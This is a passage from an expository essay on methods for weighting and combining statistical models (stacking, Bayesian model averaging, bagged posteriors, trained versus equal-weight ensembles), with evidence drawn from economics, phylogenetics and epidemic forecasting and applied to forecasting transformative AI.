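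The single-variable regressions are a harder test, because every candidate omits 14 of the 15 causes. Stacking beat the six other methods, including BMA and two ways of picking a single model, at sample sizes from 5 to 200, but its forecasts still could not approach the truth. Merlise Clyde explains in a comment on the paper that the weights must add up to 1, so a mixture averages effects that should be added. Suppose a chip shortage and a new law would each delay an AI milestone by five years, and each of two models includes only one of them. If both happen, the delay is ten years, but any mixture of the two models has an average delay of five.

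### Why BMA did badly with the true model on the list

BMA does poorly in the nested simulation, even though the largest regression is the true model and BMA might be expected to win in such an M-closed problem. Yao and colleagues blame the priors. BMA is optimal on average over truths drawn from the prior, but their prior gave every coefficient a scale of 10. The true coefficients run from about 0.1 to 0.8, far smaller than typical draws from that prior.

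By the rough approximation to the marginal likelihood in the previous section, each extra coefficient cuts a model's marginal likelihood by a factor of about 140 with 200 observations, before accounting for any improvement in fit. The weakest predictor typically improves the fit by a factor of less than ten, so BMA gives more weight to a model without it. The improvement in fit would typically outweigh the penalty only with about 900 observations. BMA would therefore find the true model eventually, but this is of little benefit to an analyst with 200 observations.

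Another experiment bears on the proposal to add the mixture itself to the list of candidates and update by Bayes' rule. It used three single-variable regressions as candidates and samples of 3 to 50 observations. Stacking the separately fitted regressions gave better forecasts than fitting them jointly as one mixture, and the joint fit took about 30 times as long. The joint mixture had to estimate the weights and all the regressions from the same few observations, whereas Model C in the earlier coin-like example had only one unknown quantity.

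### Five observations per parameter

Stacking depends on held-out scores, and refitting a model once for every observation is slow. Yao and colleagues instead fit each model once and reweight the results to imitate leaving out each observation in turn. They checked this shortcut on samples of 30 to 200 observations with 20 predictors, comparing its scores with those on 200 new observations.

They found that the held-out scores were poor when a model had fewer than about five observations per parameter. The relative error also depended on the model's complexity, so it could change the ranking of simple and complex models. Grünwald and de Heide's polynomial example, in which stacking overfitted, used 50 observations for models with up to about 30 coefficients, so its largest models were far below this threshold.

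Trusting a model's score requires at least five observations per parameter. A growth curve with four parameters therefore needs at least 20, but records of AI capability are short. Even with more observations than the minimum, the weights can be unreliable. In the earlier example, ten trials were too few to weight the two models well, although neither model had any parameters.

### Softening the weights with pseudo-BMA+

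*Pseudo-BMA* keeps the form of BMA but replaces the marginal likelihood with held-out scores. If $S_k$ is model *k*'s total held-out log score, its weight is

$$w_k = \frac{e^{S_k}}{\sum_j e^{S_j}}.$$

This removes most of the sensitivity to wide priors, but the exponential still turns small differences in average score into extreme weights. *Pseudo-BMA+* allows for the chance that another sample would have produced different scores. It gives the observations random weights that add up to 1, recalculates the totals and the model weights, repeats this many times, and averages the model weights.

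In the previous section's two-model example, with 50 successes in 100 trials, pseudo-BMA and BMA both give B odds of 2,780 to 1. Pseudo-BMA+ gives B a weight of about 0.74 and forecasts 0.61, between BMA's 0.75 and stacking's 0.50. Its weight on B is close to the chance that B would score better than A in a new sample of the same size. With 500 successes in 1,000 trials, that weight rises to about 0.98, so pseudo-BMA+ also converges on one model, but more slowly.

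In the single-variable regressions, pseudo-BMA+ beat plain pseudo-BMA throughout but did worse than stacking with larger samples. Yao and colleagues recommend pseudo-BMA+ mainly as a substitute for stacking that takes less computation, and as a starting point for finding the stacking weights.

Pseudo-BMA+ does not solve the problem of copies either. Stan's *Bayesian Stacking and Pseudo-BMA weights using the loo package*, a software guide, illustrates this with four regressions that predict the energy content of primates' milk. Listing a model with no predictors, the weakest-looking type, ten times substantially lowers the best model's weight under a close relative of pseudo-BMA but leaves its stacking weight almost the same. Methods of the pseudo-BMA family score each model separately, so each copy gets as much weight as the original, whereas stacking sets all the weights together.

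### Letting the weights vary

Ordinary stacking uses the same weights for every case, even if one model is better for coding tasks, say, and another for scientific reasoning. Yao, Pirš and colleagues (2021), in *Bayesian hierarchical stacking*, let the weights depend on the circumstances. For cases in group *g*,

$$w_{k}(g) = \frac{e^{\alpha_{kg}}}{\sum_j e^{\alpha_{jg}}}, \qquad \alpha_{kg} \sim \mathrm{Normal}(\mu_k, \sigma_k).$$

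Here $\mu_k$ sets model *k*'s typical weight and $\sigma_k$ controls how far the weight can vary between groups. The method reduces to ordinary stacking when every $\sigma_k$ is close to zero, and amounts to stacking each group separately when they are all very large. It estimates $\sigma_k$ from the data, and groups with few observations stay close to the average weights.

The paper also interprets ordinary stacking weights. When the models' forecasts differ sharply, a model's weight is approximately the share of cases in which it gives the actual outcome a higher probability than any other model does. In one example, outcomes are spread evenly between −3 and 1. One model puts 99% of its probability between −4 and 0, and the other puts 99% between 0 and 2. The first model is better for three quarters of the outcomes, and its stacking weight is 0.755. If an analyst can tell in advance which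 kinds of cases favour each model, varying the weights from case to case should improve the forecast.

One test of hierarchical stacking used a survey of 3,020 households in Bangladesh whose drinking water was affected by arsenic. Five regressions predicted whether a household would switch to a neighbour's well. Across 50 random splits into 2,000 households for fitting and 1,020 for testing, hierarchical stacking had the best average log score and the smallest calibration error (the gap between forecast probabilities and observed frequencies). Estimating the varying weights without the shared prior pushed nearly all of them to 0 or 1 and gave the worst calibration.

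The second test on real data combined eight models of polls for the 2016 US presidential election, with weights that varied by state. Each week's weights came from the previous four weeks of polls. Hierarchical stacking forecast the next week's polls best overall, followed by ordinary stacking, separate stacking for each state and choosing one model. In states with few polls, however, hierarchical stacking only matched ordinary stacking. Its overall advantage shrank as the election approached because the models' forecasts became more alike.

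If the mix of cases changes, hierarchical stacking can apply the weights it has learned for each kind of case. But this assumes that outcomes for each kind still follow the same pattern. For a kind of case that has never occurred, the weights come mostly from the average over past kinds.

### Stacking models written by a language model

*Stacking-Based Weighting for Large Language Bayes in M-Open Settings* tests the effect of replacing likelihood weights with stacking when a language model writes the candidate models. In *Large Language Bayes*, a language model reads a description of a problem and writes many small statistical programs, which the system fits and averages. The three test tasks used US government estimates of each county's expected annual losses from hurricanes, inland floods and wildfires. For each task, the language model wrote 250 programs, and the researchers discarded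 duplicates and any that didn't run. They fitted the rest to data from 20 counties and tested the combined forecasts on 10 others.

| Task | Largest BMA weight | Largest stacking weights | BMA test score | Stacking test score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hurricane | 1.000 | 0.759, 0.238 | −5.983 | −5.999 |
| Inland flood | 1.000 | 0.588, 0.412 | −370.340 | −370.340 |
| Wildfire | 0.998 | 0.666, 0.334 | −177.922 | −177.897 |

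BMA put nearly all its weight on one program in every task, as theory predicts when all the candidate models are false. Stacking spread its weight over two programs but predicted no better overall. It did slightly worse on hurricanes, where it gave almost no weight to the program with the most weight under BMA, and slightly better on wildfires. With ten test counties per task, these differences are weak evidence about which method predicts better.

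The flood result suggests that a wider spread of weights need not represent uncertainty about the models, which is why the authors count it as a benefit in itself. Stacking moved 41% of the weight to a second program without changing the score to three decimal places, which would be very unlikely unless the two programs made nearly identical forecasts. The authors removed duplicates by comparing code, which would not catch two different programs that describe the same model.

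The flood and wildfire scores are also so low that the combined forecasts must have given some actual losses almost no probability. Changing the weights cannot fix this if every program gave those losses almost no probability. With only 20 counties for fitting, any program with more than four parameters had fewer than five observations per parameter.

### The choice of truth and test data

In the simulations where stacking won clearly, the researchers chose the true process as well as the candidate models. The regression design came from Leo Breiman's 1996 work comparing stacking with selecting a single model. In the bell-curve simulation, the true mean lies between two candidates, so their errors can cancel, which they cannot do under Clyde's alternative truth, centred on 42. Bertrand Clarke adds that a simulated problem is M-open only by agreement, because the researchers could have included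 the true model among the candidates. Forecasters of transformative AI do not have that option.

Another discussant, Tianjian Zhou, notes that the candidates in every example came from the same family, such as regressions with different predictors. AI timeline models come from different families. The experiments don't show whether this makes stacking more useful, by making the models' errors less alike, or less useful, by making the models harder to score on the same data.

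The simulations also supply up to 200 outcomes of exactly the kind the forecaster wants to predict, and the test data come from the same process as the data used to set the weights. The second condition matters a great deal. If the true mean in the bell-curve simulation moved from 3.4 to 5 after the weights were set, stacking's 60/40 mixture would lose about 1.0 per observation compared with the truth. BMA, with its weight on the curve centred on 3, would lose 2.0. Equal weights on all eight curves would lose only 0.67, although they were far worse than either method before the change.

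## Posterior weights on real data

Nobody knows the true process behind real data, so posterior weights need a different test. Researchers can resample the data and check whether the same model still gets the most weight, or they can score the weighted forecasts on later outcomes. Posterior weights have done badly on the first test in economics, neuroscience and evolutionary biology. Their results on the second are more mixed.

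### Nine models of the US economy

Central banks use dynamic stochastic general equilibrium (DSGE) models, which derive the path of an economy from the decisions of households and firms. The usual starting point is a model that Frank Smets and Rafael Wouters published in 2007. It predicts seven US series, including consumption, inflation and wages. Smets and Wouters compared it with eight variants that each held a parameter at a set value. One variant, M3, had a posterior probability of 0.99, and the base model had 0.01.

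Oelrich, Ding and colleagues (2020), in *When are Bayesian model probabilities overconfident?*, tested how much that result depended on the sample. They built 1,000 artificial histories by joining randomly chosen blocks of consecutive quarters, which preserves most of the dependence between one quarter and the next, and recalculated the nine probabilities for each history. In 35% of the histories, one model had a probability above 0.99, but five different models reached that level across those histories. Variant M7, which had a probability of 0.00 on the original data, exceeded 0.9 in a large fraction of the histories. Smets and Wouters apparently gave the 0.99 little weight, since they used the base model for the rest of their article.

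The second case concerns how three brain regions interact when people hear intelligible speech. The candidate models differ in where the sound signal enters and in which connections the task affects. The original study gave a probability of 1.00 to models in which the signal enters only through region P, at the back of the left temporal lobe. Oelrich and colleagues found the same after removing one subject whose data duplicated another's, leaving 25 subjects. But when they resampled the subjects, some samples gave conclusive evidence that the signal enters through a different region, A. In 10,000 resamples comparing P with A, most gave very strong evidence for one or the other, usually P.

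A posterior probability depends on the data, so it should vary somewhat between samples. But if one of two models is true and both have equal prior probability, the data should favour the false one by 99 to 1 or more in at most one sample in 99, on average over the true model's prior over its parameters. If samples often give conclusive support to different models, that is a sign that neither model is true.

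### What makes the posterior odds unstable

To find the causes, Oelrich and colleagues analysed two linear regressions that may both be wrong. The *Bayes factor* $B_{12}$ is the ratio of the two models' marginal likelihoods, which equals the posterior odds when the prior odds are even. If both models assume noise with variance $\sigma^2$ and the real noise has variance $\sigma_*^2$, then across repeated samples

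$$\mathrm{Var}(\log B_{12}) = \frac{\sigma_*^2}{\sigma^2} \cdot \frac{\lVert \hat\mu_1 - \hat\mu_2 \rVert^2}{\sigma^2} + \frac{\sigma_*^4}{2\sigma^4}\, \lVert H_1 - H_2 \rVert_F^2 .$$

Here $\hat\mu_1$ and $\hat\mu_2$ are the two models' best approximations to the true averages, so the first term is large when these approximations differ greatly. The matrix $H_k$ turns the data into model *k*'s fitted values. The squared size of $H_1 - H_2$ measures the flexibility that the models do not share, and with nearly flat priors and unrelated predictors it is the total number of parameters in the two models. Both terms grow when the models understate the noise.

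Suppose two regressions are equally close to the truth and have three parameters each, with none in common. On 20 observations, their best fitted values typically differ by one standard deviation of the assumed noise. If that noise level is right, the two variance terms are 20 and 3, so the log Bayes factor has a standard deviation of 4.8. Odds of 99 to 1 correspond to a log Bayes factor of 4.6, so about a third of samples would give one model or the other a probability above 0.99, even though neither is better. If the real noise has twice the assumed standard deviation, the terms rise to 80 and 48, and the share of such samples rises to about two thirds. The share falls below 1% if the noise level is right, the models have two of their three parameters in common, and their fitted values differ by only a tenth of a standard deviation.

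A short list of discipline-specific AI models meets all three conditions of the unstable case. A compute model and a growth model describe different mechanisms, so their best approximations probably differ in shape. They share few parameters, because a growth model has no parameter for the computation that evolution performed. They are also likely to understate the noise if they represent progress as a smooth trend and leave out chip shortages, new laws and changes in how benchmarks work. This is an inference from results on linear regression, because Oelrich and colleagues did not study models of this kind. It applies only when there are enough outcomes to separate the models, such as a long series of benchmark results.

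The theorem also complicates the common advice, which David Draper gave in 1995, to compare widely different models that "stake out the corners in the model space". Oelrich and colleagues agree with it when the analyst can also fill the space between the corners, ideally with a continuous range of models. When the list contains only the corners, posterior weights are very likely to be overconfident. Andrew Gelman, a co-author of the stacking paper, made a similar distinction in a 2024 blog post also titled *When are Bayesian model probabilities overconfident?*. He is usually content with full Bayesian inference for continuous parameters, but thinks stacking and similar methods work much better for a list of separate models. He finds this distinction puzzling, because an analyst can turn a list into a continuous range or the reverse.

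The nine economic models seem to contradict this explanation, because they are very similar to one another. Extending the theorem to several outcome series may resolve the conflict. Small differences between models can matter a lot if they affect a combination of series whose real variation the models understate. Earlier work on a related DSGE model found that its overall forecasting score depended almost entirely on errors in employment, which central banks care about less than most other series. A joint score for AI models on computing power, benchmark results and revenue could also depend mostly on one of the three.

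### Evolutionary trees

Biologists use posterior probabilities to choose between possible family trees for a group of species. The first such calculation compared five species of great apes at 739 sites in their DNA and gave a biologically reasonable tree a probability of 0.9999. *The good, the bad, and the ugly* (Yang and Zhu, 2018) reports that probabilities of 100% later became so common that many papers now print only those below 100%. Some of these probabilities must be too high, because researchers have obtained conflicting trees, each with very high probability, by changing the evolutionary model or by analysing proteins instead of the DNA that encodes them.

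Resampling gives a less confident answer here too. *Bayesian and maximum likelihood phylogenetic analyses of protein sequence data* (Mar, Harlow and Ragan, 2005) compared the posterior probability of a group of species with the share of resampled datasets in which a standard non-Bayesian method recovered that group. On real protein data, posterior probabilities reached 100% when that share was about 80%.

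Yang and Zhu illustrate the problem using a fair coin and two equally wrong models, which put the chance of heads at 0.4 and 0.6. A small random surplus of heads or tails produces extreme odds. Each model's posterior probability stays between 0.01 and 0.99 only if the number of heads is within five of exactly half, however many tosses there are. That happens in 27% of samples of 1,000 tosses, 2.8% of samples of 100,000 and 0.9% of samples of a million. In the rest, one model gets more than 99% of the weight, although the data contain no evidence that it is better.

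Changing the first model to 0.42 makes it the better of the two, and its probability approaches 1 as the number of tosses grows. But in 14.8% of samples of 1,000 tosses, the worse model gets a probability above 0.99. If one of the models were true, this would happen in at most about 1% of samples. The error rate is above 1% for every sample size from 36 to 11,611 tosses. Yang and Zhu conclude that the method becomes overconfident before it becomes reliable.

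The models must also err in opposite directions. When Yang and Zhu compared a model of 0.4 with one of 0.42, the better model correctly dominated. Their mathematical results cover independent observations and models that are equally or nearly equally wrong, so they don't show how often real comparisons are this close. Yang and Zhu suggest that near-ties are probably a major cause of the extreme probabilities for trees, but not a complete explanation.

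### Averaging the posterior over resampled data

Resampling can correct unstable weights as well as reveal them. Huggins and Miller (2020), in *Reproducible Model Selection Using Bagged Posteriors*, draw about 100 new datasets at random from the original observations, with repeats allowed. They calculate the posterior weights for each dataset and then average them:

$$Q^*(M_k \mid y) \approx \frac{1}{B} \sum_{b=1}^{B} p(M_k \mid y^*_{(b)}),$$

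where $y^*_{(b)}$ is the *b*th resampled dataset and $B$ is the number of datasets. The result is a *bagged posterior*.

Huggins and Miller prove that when two equally wrong models make different predictions, the ordinary posterior probability of either one ends up near 0 or near 1, with equal chances. If the resampled datasets are as large as the original, the bagged probability is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. If their size is a shrinking fraction of the original, it converges to one half. When one model is better, bagging makes serious errors rarer. For example, if the better model's expected lead in log odds is twice the lead's standard deviation, the ordinary posterior strongly favors the worse model in about 1 experiment in 50, while the bagged posterior gives that model more than 90% in about 7 in 100,000.

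Huggins and Miller also tested the method on four real datasets, two of them about house prices. The task was to choose which variables to include in a regression. They split each dataset into three or five parts and analysed each part separately. The bagged probabilities generally varied less between parts and stayed closer to the results from the full data.

The contrast was sharper for a family tree of 13 whale species, with a hippopotamus included to locate the root. The researchers analysed the genetic data under five evolutionary models and measured how much the sets of trees holding 99% of the probability overlapped. Under ordinary posteriors, the simplest model overlapped with each of the others by at most 0.2%. The bagged posteriors typically overlapped by 30% to 50%. Posteriors can overlap simply because they are vague, but under four of the five models the bagged posterior still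 gave substantial probability to the two trees that the most flexible DNA model had singled out.

Bagging produces steadier weights, but they still measure how likely each model is to be the closest one rather than how well the mixture predicts. In the earlier example of an event with probability 0.5 and two wrong models, bagging gives about the same weights and forecast as pseudo-BMA+. The theory covers only independent observations, and most records of AI progress are time series. An analyst could resample blocks of time instead, as Oelrich and colleagues did, but Huggins and Miller leave the theory for that case to future work.

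### Pools of economic forecasts

Economists have long records of scored forecasts, so they can test how well different weights predict. *Optimal Prediction Pools* (Geweke and Amisano, 2009) combined six models of daily returns on the S&P 500 share index over 7,324 trading days from 1976 to 2005. Its "optimal pool" is stacking with the log score, except that every score comes from a forecast made before the outcome.

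The best single model was t-GARCH, in which turbulent days tend to follow one another and extreme returns are fairly common. It beat the runner-up by 19 points of total log score, which would amount to posterior odds of roughly 200 million to 1. Yet the best pool gave t-GARCH a weight of only 0.417, with 0.319 and 0.264 for two other models, and scored 53 points higher than t-GARCH alone. When the weights were recalculated each day from past data, the advantage was 50 points. That total over 7,324 days is strong evidence that the pool was better, but on a typical day the pool gave the actual return a probability density only about 0.7% higher than t-GARCH did.

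The weights did not measure how much each model contributed. Removing t-GARCH, which had the largest weight, lowered the pool's score by 16 points, while removing the third model, which switches between hidden market states and had the smallest weight, lowered it by 31. The other models could largely replace t-GARCH but not the third model.

In *Prediction with Misspecified Models*, Geweke and Amisano give an artificial example in which including an inferior model improves forecasts. Model 1 predicts well most of the time but assigns less than 0.1% probability to a range of outcomes that occurs about 5% of the time. Model 2 predicts much worse overall but covers that range. After 100 observations, BMA typically gives model 2 a weight of about 2 × 10<sup>−17</sup>. The best pool gives it a weight of 9%, which raises the expected log score from −269 to −230, close to the true process's score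 of −225.

The macroeconomic evidence is closer to AI forecasting, because the models come from different traditions. *Prediction Using Several Macroeconomic Models* (Amisano and Geweke, 2012) uses the Smets–Wouters DSGE model and two models that rely much less on economic theory. One is a vector autoregression (VAR), which predicts each series from recent values of all of them, and the other is a dynamic factor model, which explains many series by a few common influences. Each model forecast seven US series one quarter ahead for 184 quarters. The table gives total log scores, with equal weights at the start of each period.

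| Period | Largest BMA weight at the end | BMA | Stacking, updated each quarter | Equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1966–1984 | Factor model, 1.00 | −541.75 | −529.97 | −526.06 |
| 1985–2007 | VAR, 1.00 | −411.97 | −407.58 | −411.36 |
| 2008–2011 | DSGE, 0.84 | −101.68 | −104.73 | −99.30 |
| 1966–2011 | Factor model, 1.00 | −1084.96 | −1043.41 | −1036.72 |

BMA gave the most weight to a different model in each period. Over the full record, it scored 1.10 points lower than the factor model, the best single model. This gap equals ln 3, the largest possible under BMA's guarantee with three models. Equal weights scored 48 points higher than BMA, so they gave the average quarter's outcome a probability density about 30% higher than BMA did.

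From 1985 to 2007, when one model was clearly best, BMA almost matched equal weights. From 2008 to 2011 it beat stacking, which had only 16 quarters of data from which to estimate its weights. BMA's worst problem was that its weights could not shift once they had settled on a model. Resetting them to equal in 1985 and 2008 would have improved BMA's total by about 30 points, but it would still have trailed equal weights by 19, and nobody could have known those dates in advance.

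Amisano and Geweke think equal weights may have done so well because all three models had already "held their own in the marketplace" of macroeconomic prediction. Nobody has selected AI timeline models this way, so weighting the existing ones equally could do much worse.

### Confidence in a model and confidence in a forecast

Posterior weights can be overconfident about which model is true without making the final forecast overconfident. Suppose the two models in the fair-coin example put the chance of heads at 0.49 and 0.51. About 91% of million-toss samples would give one of them a probability above 0.99. That certainty is unjustified, but the resulting forecast is wrong by only 0.01. If the models were at 0.4 and 0.6, the same certainty would produce an error of 0.1 and a loss in average log score about 100 times larger.

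Amisano and Geweke used two versions of the VAR, one with the levels of some series and the other with their growth rates. The posterior odds favoured the growth-rate version by more than 10 billion to 1. Yet replacing it with the levels version made the three-model pools only modestly worse, because the two versions' forecasts were much more like each other than like the other models' forecasts. The flood-loss programs in the previous section are a more extreme example, since their forecasts are nearly identical.

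Forecasts can also be overconfident even when the weights are not overconfident. Amisano and Geweke tested the calibration of each of the three main models and found that extreme quarters happened more often than the models implied. Averaging over all plausible parameter values, instead of using only the most probable ones, raised the probability density that the forecasts gave the outcomes by 50% on average. Weighting the models equally then raised it another 42% over the typical single model. So an AI forecaster who combines several models but runs each with only its best-guess inputs may gain less from combining them than from using input ranges that reflect the real uncertainty.

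False certainty about the model is harmful in forecasting transformative AI because the candidate models differ so much. If one model gets nearly all the posterior weight, its dates largely determine the combined forecast. The danger is greatest when two models agree about the next few years but disagree about the long run. Their forecasts of next year's benchmark results could be almost identical, so the choice between them would hardly affect accuracy on that proxy. But small differences could still accumulate into overwhelming posterior odds, which would then determine the forecast for 2050.

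### Ensemble BMA and the simple average

Political scientists have reported better results with ensemble BMA. Montgomery, Hollenbach and Ward (2012), in *Improving Predictions Using Ensemble Bayesian Model Averaging*, found that it forecast more accurately out of sample than the models it combined in three applications. Despite its name, the method sets weights by how well the mixture performed in an earlier validation period, which makes it closer to stacking than to textbook posterior weighting. Its success is not evidence for weighting models by their probability of being true. Beating the separate models is also a modest test, and equal weights did so too in the macroeconomic study.

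Graefe, Küchenhoff and colleagues (2015), in *Limitations of Ensemble Bayesian Model Averaging for forecasting social science problems*, compared ensemble BMA with a simple average, a more demanding test. They reviewed five earlier studies of economic forecasting and found that the simple average was more accurate in four of them, and that ensemble BMA's error was 5% higher on average. They then reanalysed and extended a published study of US presidential elections and found that ensemble BMA's error was 33% higher. According to Graefe's earlier conference abstract, *Combining Forecasts*, the original election study had set out to show that ensemble BMA was useful.

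Five studies and one election series are a small sample, and a 5% difference in error might not hold up in a larger one. The result also fits a known pattern. *The PollyVote Forecast for the 2016 American Presidential Election* (2016) notes that simple averages tend to do better when there are many forecasts and the best weights are nearly equal. In *Calibrating ensemble forecasting models with sparse data in the social sciences*, Montgomery, Hollenbach and Ward (2015) acknowledge that the standard version of their method needs many past outcomes, relatively few models and few missing forecasts, conditions that social-science data generally do not meet. Presidential elections supply only one outcome every four years, so there are few results from which to estimate separate weights for several models.

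## Weighted ensembles in epidemic and weather forecasting

Epidemic and weather forecasters see outcomes within days or weeks, so they can learn weights from past forecasts and test those weights on new ones. In both fields, learned weights have performed better than equal weights when the same models stayed accurate, and often worse when the best model kept changing.

### How a forecast hub works

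A *forecast hub* collects forecasts of the same quantities from many teams in a common format, combines them by a fixed rule and scores them all once the outcomes are known. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and a laboratory at the University of Massachusetts Amherst launched one for COVID-19 in April 2020. Each week, teams forecast the number of deaths that each state would report over the next four weeks. They gave 23 quantiles for each forecast, such as the number that they thought deaths had a 90% chance of not exceeding. The hub combined these into an ensemble forecast, which the CDC used in its public statements.

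A set of quantiles does not give the probability of each exact outcome, so the hub could not use the log score. It used the *weighted interval score* (WIS), which is an error, so lower is better. For an interval from $l$ to $u$ that should contain the outcome $y$ with probability $1 - \alpha$, the score is

$$(u - l) + \frac{2}{\alpha}\max(l - y,\, 0) + \frac{2}{\alpha}\max(y - u,\, 0).$$

If a team gives a 50% interval of 40 to 60 deaths and 30 people die, it scores 20 for the interval's width and 4 × 10 = 40 for the miss, a total of 60. The weighted interval score (WIS) combines such scores for several intervals with the error of the median forecast. A model's *relative WIS* is its WIS divided by that of a simple baseline, after adjusting for which forecasts the model made. The baseline expects next week's number to equal last week's.

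*Evaluation of individual and ensemble probabilistic forecasts of COVID-19 mortality* (Cramer, Ray and colleagues, 2022) compared 28 models, including the baseline and the ensemble, over 79 weeks. The ensemble gave every team equal weight. It had the lowest relative WIS, 0.61, but the best individual models were close, at 0.63 and 0.64. Ten models, including the baseline, scored 1 or more. The ensemble was also the most consistent, ranking in the top half for more than 75% of its forecasts, although it made the single best forecast less often than any other model.

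The ensemble was least reliable when the epidemic changed direction. It tended to forecast too few deaths while they were rising and too many while they were falling. Forecasts were also less accurate further ahead. Forecasts four weeks ahead had about 76% more error than forecasts one week ahead, and the two teams that forecast 20 weeks ahead for every state had 2.9 to 4 times as much. In September 2021 the hub dropped case forecasts more than a week ahead from its main ensemble because they were unreliable, according to *The United States COVID-19 Forecast Hub dataset*.

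### Stacking seven influenza seasons

The clearest success for learned weights came in forecasting seasonal influenza, where forecasters had years of comparable outcomes. The CDC has run a flu forecasting contest called FluSight since 2013. In 2017, four of the participating teams formed the FluSight Network and pooled 21 models. *Accuracy of real-time multi-model ensemble forecasts for seasonal influenza* (Reich, McGowan and colleagues, 2019) describes how they stacked the models.

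Each model forecast seven targets, such as the share of doctor's visits for flu-like illness next week and the height of the season's peak, for the whole country and each of ten regions. The forecasts covered the seven seasons from 2010/11 to 2016/17 and, as far as possible, used only data available at the time. The researchers compared equal weights with four stacking schemes, leaving out one season at a time. They scored each scheme by the geometric mean of the probabilities it gave to a narrow band around the outcome.

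| Stacking scheme | Weights to estimate | Score on left-out seasons |
|---|---|---|
| One set of weights for everything | 20 | 0.400 |
| One set for weekly targets and one for seasonal targets | 40 | 0.406 |
| One set for each target | 140 | 0.404 |
| One set for each target in each region | 1,540 | 0.400 |

The differences were all small, but the most flexible scheme did no better than the simplest. The researchers had committed in advance to entering whichever scheme scored best, so they entered the one with 40 weights in the 2017/18 contest and kept the weights fixed all season. That season was among the most severe on record, and in some regions the peak was more than 20% higher than any previous one. The stacked ensemble still scored 0.337, against 0.321 for the CDC's equal-weight average. It beat all 21 of its component models and came second in the contest, behind an ensemble of human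 judgements.

The stacked ensemble gave the outcomes about 5% more probability than the CDC's average did. We can't attribute all of that gain to the learned weights, because the CDC averaged 28 models, more than two thirds of which were not in the Network's pool. However, Reich and colleagues report that stacking also beat an equal-weight average of the Network's own models. The CDC adopted the stacked ensemble for the following season.

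The most accurate single model received no weight because it was itself a combination of other models in the pool, so the weights did not rank the models by skill. Skill also varied from year to year, and ten models each beat the model with the best average record in at least one season. Seven seasons of data made it possible to find a mixture that worked across these changes, but a new epidemic has no earlier seasons to learn from.

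### When the best model kept changing

The COVID-19 hub tested learned weights in those harder conditions. Ray, Brooks and colleagues (2022), in *Comparing trained and untrained probabilistic ensemble forecasts of COVID-19 cases and deaths*, call an ensemble "trained" if it uses the models' past scores and "untrained" if it treats all models equally. Their main trained ensembles took the ten models with the best relative WIS over the previous 12 weeks and gave model $m$ the weight

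$$w_m = \frac{e^{-\theta r_m}}{\sum_j e^{-\theta r_j}},$$

where $r_m$ is the model's relative WIS. Setting θ to zero gives equal weights, and a large θ favours the best recent models heavily. This resembles pseudo-BMA, except that each week the researchers chose the θ that would have made the ensemble itself most accurate over the training period. They also tried choosing all the weights directly to minimise the ensemble's error, as stacking does. The best versions were about as accurate, but they were more sensitive to settings such as the length of the training period.

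Up to April 2021, the trained ensembles did better than the untrained ones for both cases and deaths. The researchers then kept their methods unchanged and tested them on new forecasts from May 2021 to March 2022. The trained ensembles still did better than the untrained ones for deaths, but worse for cases.

The trained ensemble based its weights on the previous 12 weeks and reacted too late in both the Delta and Omicron waves. In July 2021, during the Delta wave, only one model predicted that cases would grow rapidly, and for a few weeks it had by far the best score. The ensemble gave it more weight, but the model kept predicting growth as the wave subsided and soon had the worst score of all. The same thing happened with another model during the Omicron wave in January 2022. In hindsight, the best weight for each model would have risen at the start of its wave and fallen near the peak.

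Deaths were easier to forecast than cases. Because deaths follow cases, a model could use reported cases to anticipate a change in the trend of deaths, but no comparable early signal existed for cases. Two models also forecast deaths consistently well, so their past scores were a good guide to their future performance. The trained ensemble beat the untrained median in nearly every week, and the hub adopted it for deaths in November 2021.

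Limiting each model's weight reduced the errors in case forecasts. When Ray and colleagues reran the earlier forecasts, a limit of 0.2 or 0.3 worked best, and most of the improvement came near the peaks of waves. The hub used a limit of 0.3 from January 2022. But the researchers chose that limit after seeing the failures, so the rerun doesn't show how well the limit would work in the next wave.

The methods also did not transfer to Europe, where the trained ensembles did worse than the untrained median for both cases and deaths. About half of the European models covered only a few countries, so choosing the ten best models left some countries with very few forecasts to combine. The researchers suspect this caused the poor results but did not test other versions.

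### Influenza from 2022 to 2025

The CDC has since repeated the comparison for influenza hospital admissions. In *Retrospective evaluation of trained and untrained probabilistic ensemble forecasts*, Frutos, Hines and colleagues (2026) tested six trained ensembles over three seasons. Each took a weighted mean or median of the models' quantiles, with weights based on the previous two, four or six weeks and capped at 0.3. The table divides each ensemble's error by that of the untrained median, so a figure below 1 means the trained ensemble had the smaller error.

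| Trained ensemble | National 2022–23 | National 2023–24 | National 2024–25 | States 2022–23 | States 2023–24 | States 2024–25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median, 2 weeks | 1.10 | 1.02 | 0.91 | 0.87 | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| Median, 4 weeks | 0.97 | 1.11 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 1.03 | 1.01 |
| Median, 6 weeks | 0.97 | 0.91 | 1.08 | 0.92 | 0.97 | 1.01 |
| Mean, 2 weeks | 2.32 | 0.99 | 0.80 | 0.89 | 0.98 | 0.96 |
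| Mean, 4 weeks | 3.53 | 1.05 | 0.82 | 0.95 | 0.98 | 1.01 |
| Mean, 6 weeks | 3.59 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.91 | 0.94 | 1.04 |

Training helped in 23 of the 36 comparisons, and at least one trained ensemble beat the untrained median in every column. But a forecaster has to choose a method before the season starts. In 2023–24, the best trained ensembles were the six-week median for the nation and the six-week mean for the states, but in 2024–25 each came last of the six trained ensembles in its category. The 2024–25 season had several peaks and rapid changes, which may explain why shorter training periods did better. Using a mean was also risky, since the national ensembles that did so in 2022–23 had two to four times the error of the untrained median.

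Frutos and colleagues suggest that the untrained median may remain the better choice until one trained method is consistently ahead. The CDC was still using the median when their paper appeared in April 2026. The researchers could not carry weights from one season to the next because the teams and their models had changed. AI forecasters also revise their models, so a good record may belong to a version that nobody uses any more.

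### The forecast combination puzzle

Economists noticed much earlier that combining forecasts with estimated optimal weights often gives less accurate results than weighting them equally. James Stock and Mark Watson named this the "forecast combination puzzle" in 2004, according to the review *Forecast combinations* (2022). Steel recounts their finding that the best weighting schemes often adapted little or not at all to the data.

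A small example shows how this can happen. Two models forecast a benchmark score every quarter, and neither is too high or too low on average. Model A's squared error averages 100, so it typically misses by about 10 points. Model B's averages 120, or about 11 points. Their errors are positively correlated, with a covariance of 60. If the combined forecast gives A a weight of *w*, its average squared error is

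$$100w^2 + 120(1-w)^2 + 2 \times 60\,w(1-w) = 84 + 100\,(w - 0.6)^2.$$

The best weight on A is therefore 0.6, which gives an error of 84. Equal weights give 85 and A alone gives 100, so equal weights provide 15 of the 16 points of improvement possible from combining the models.

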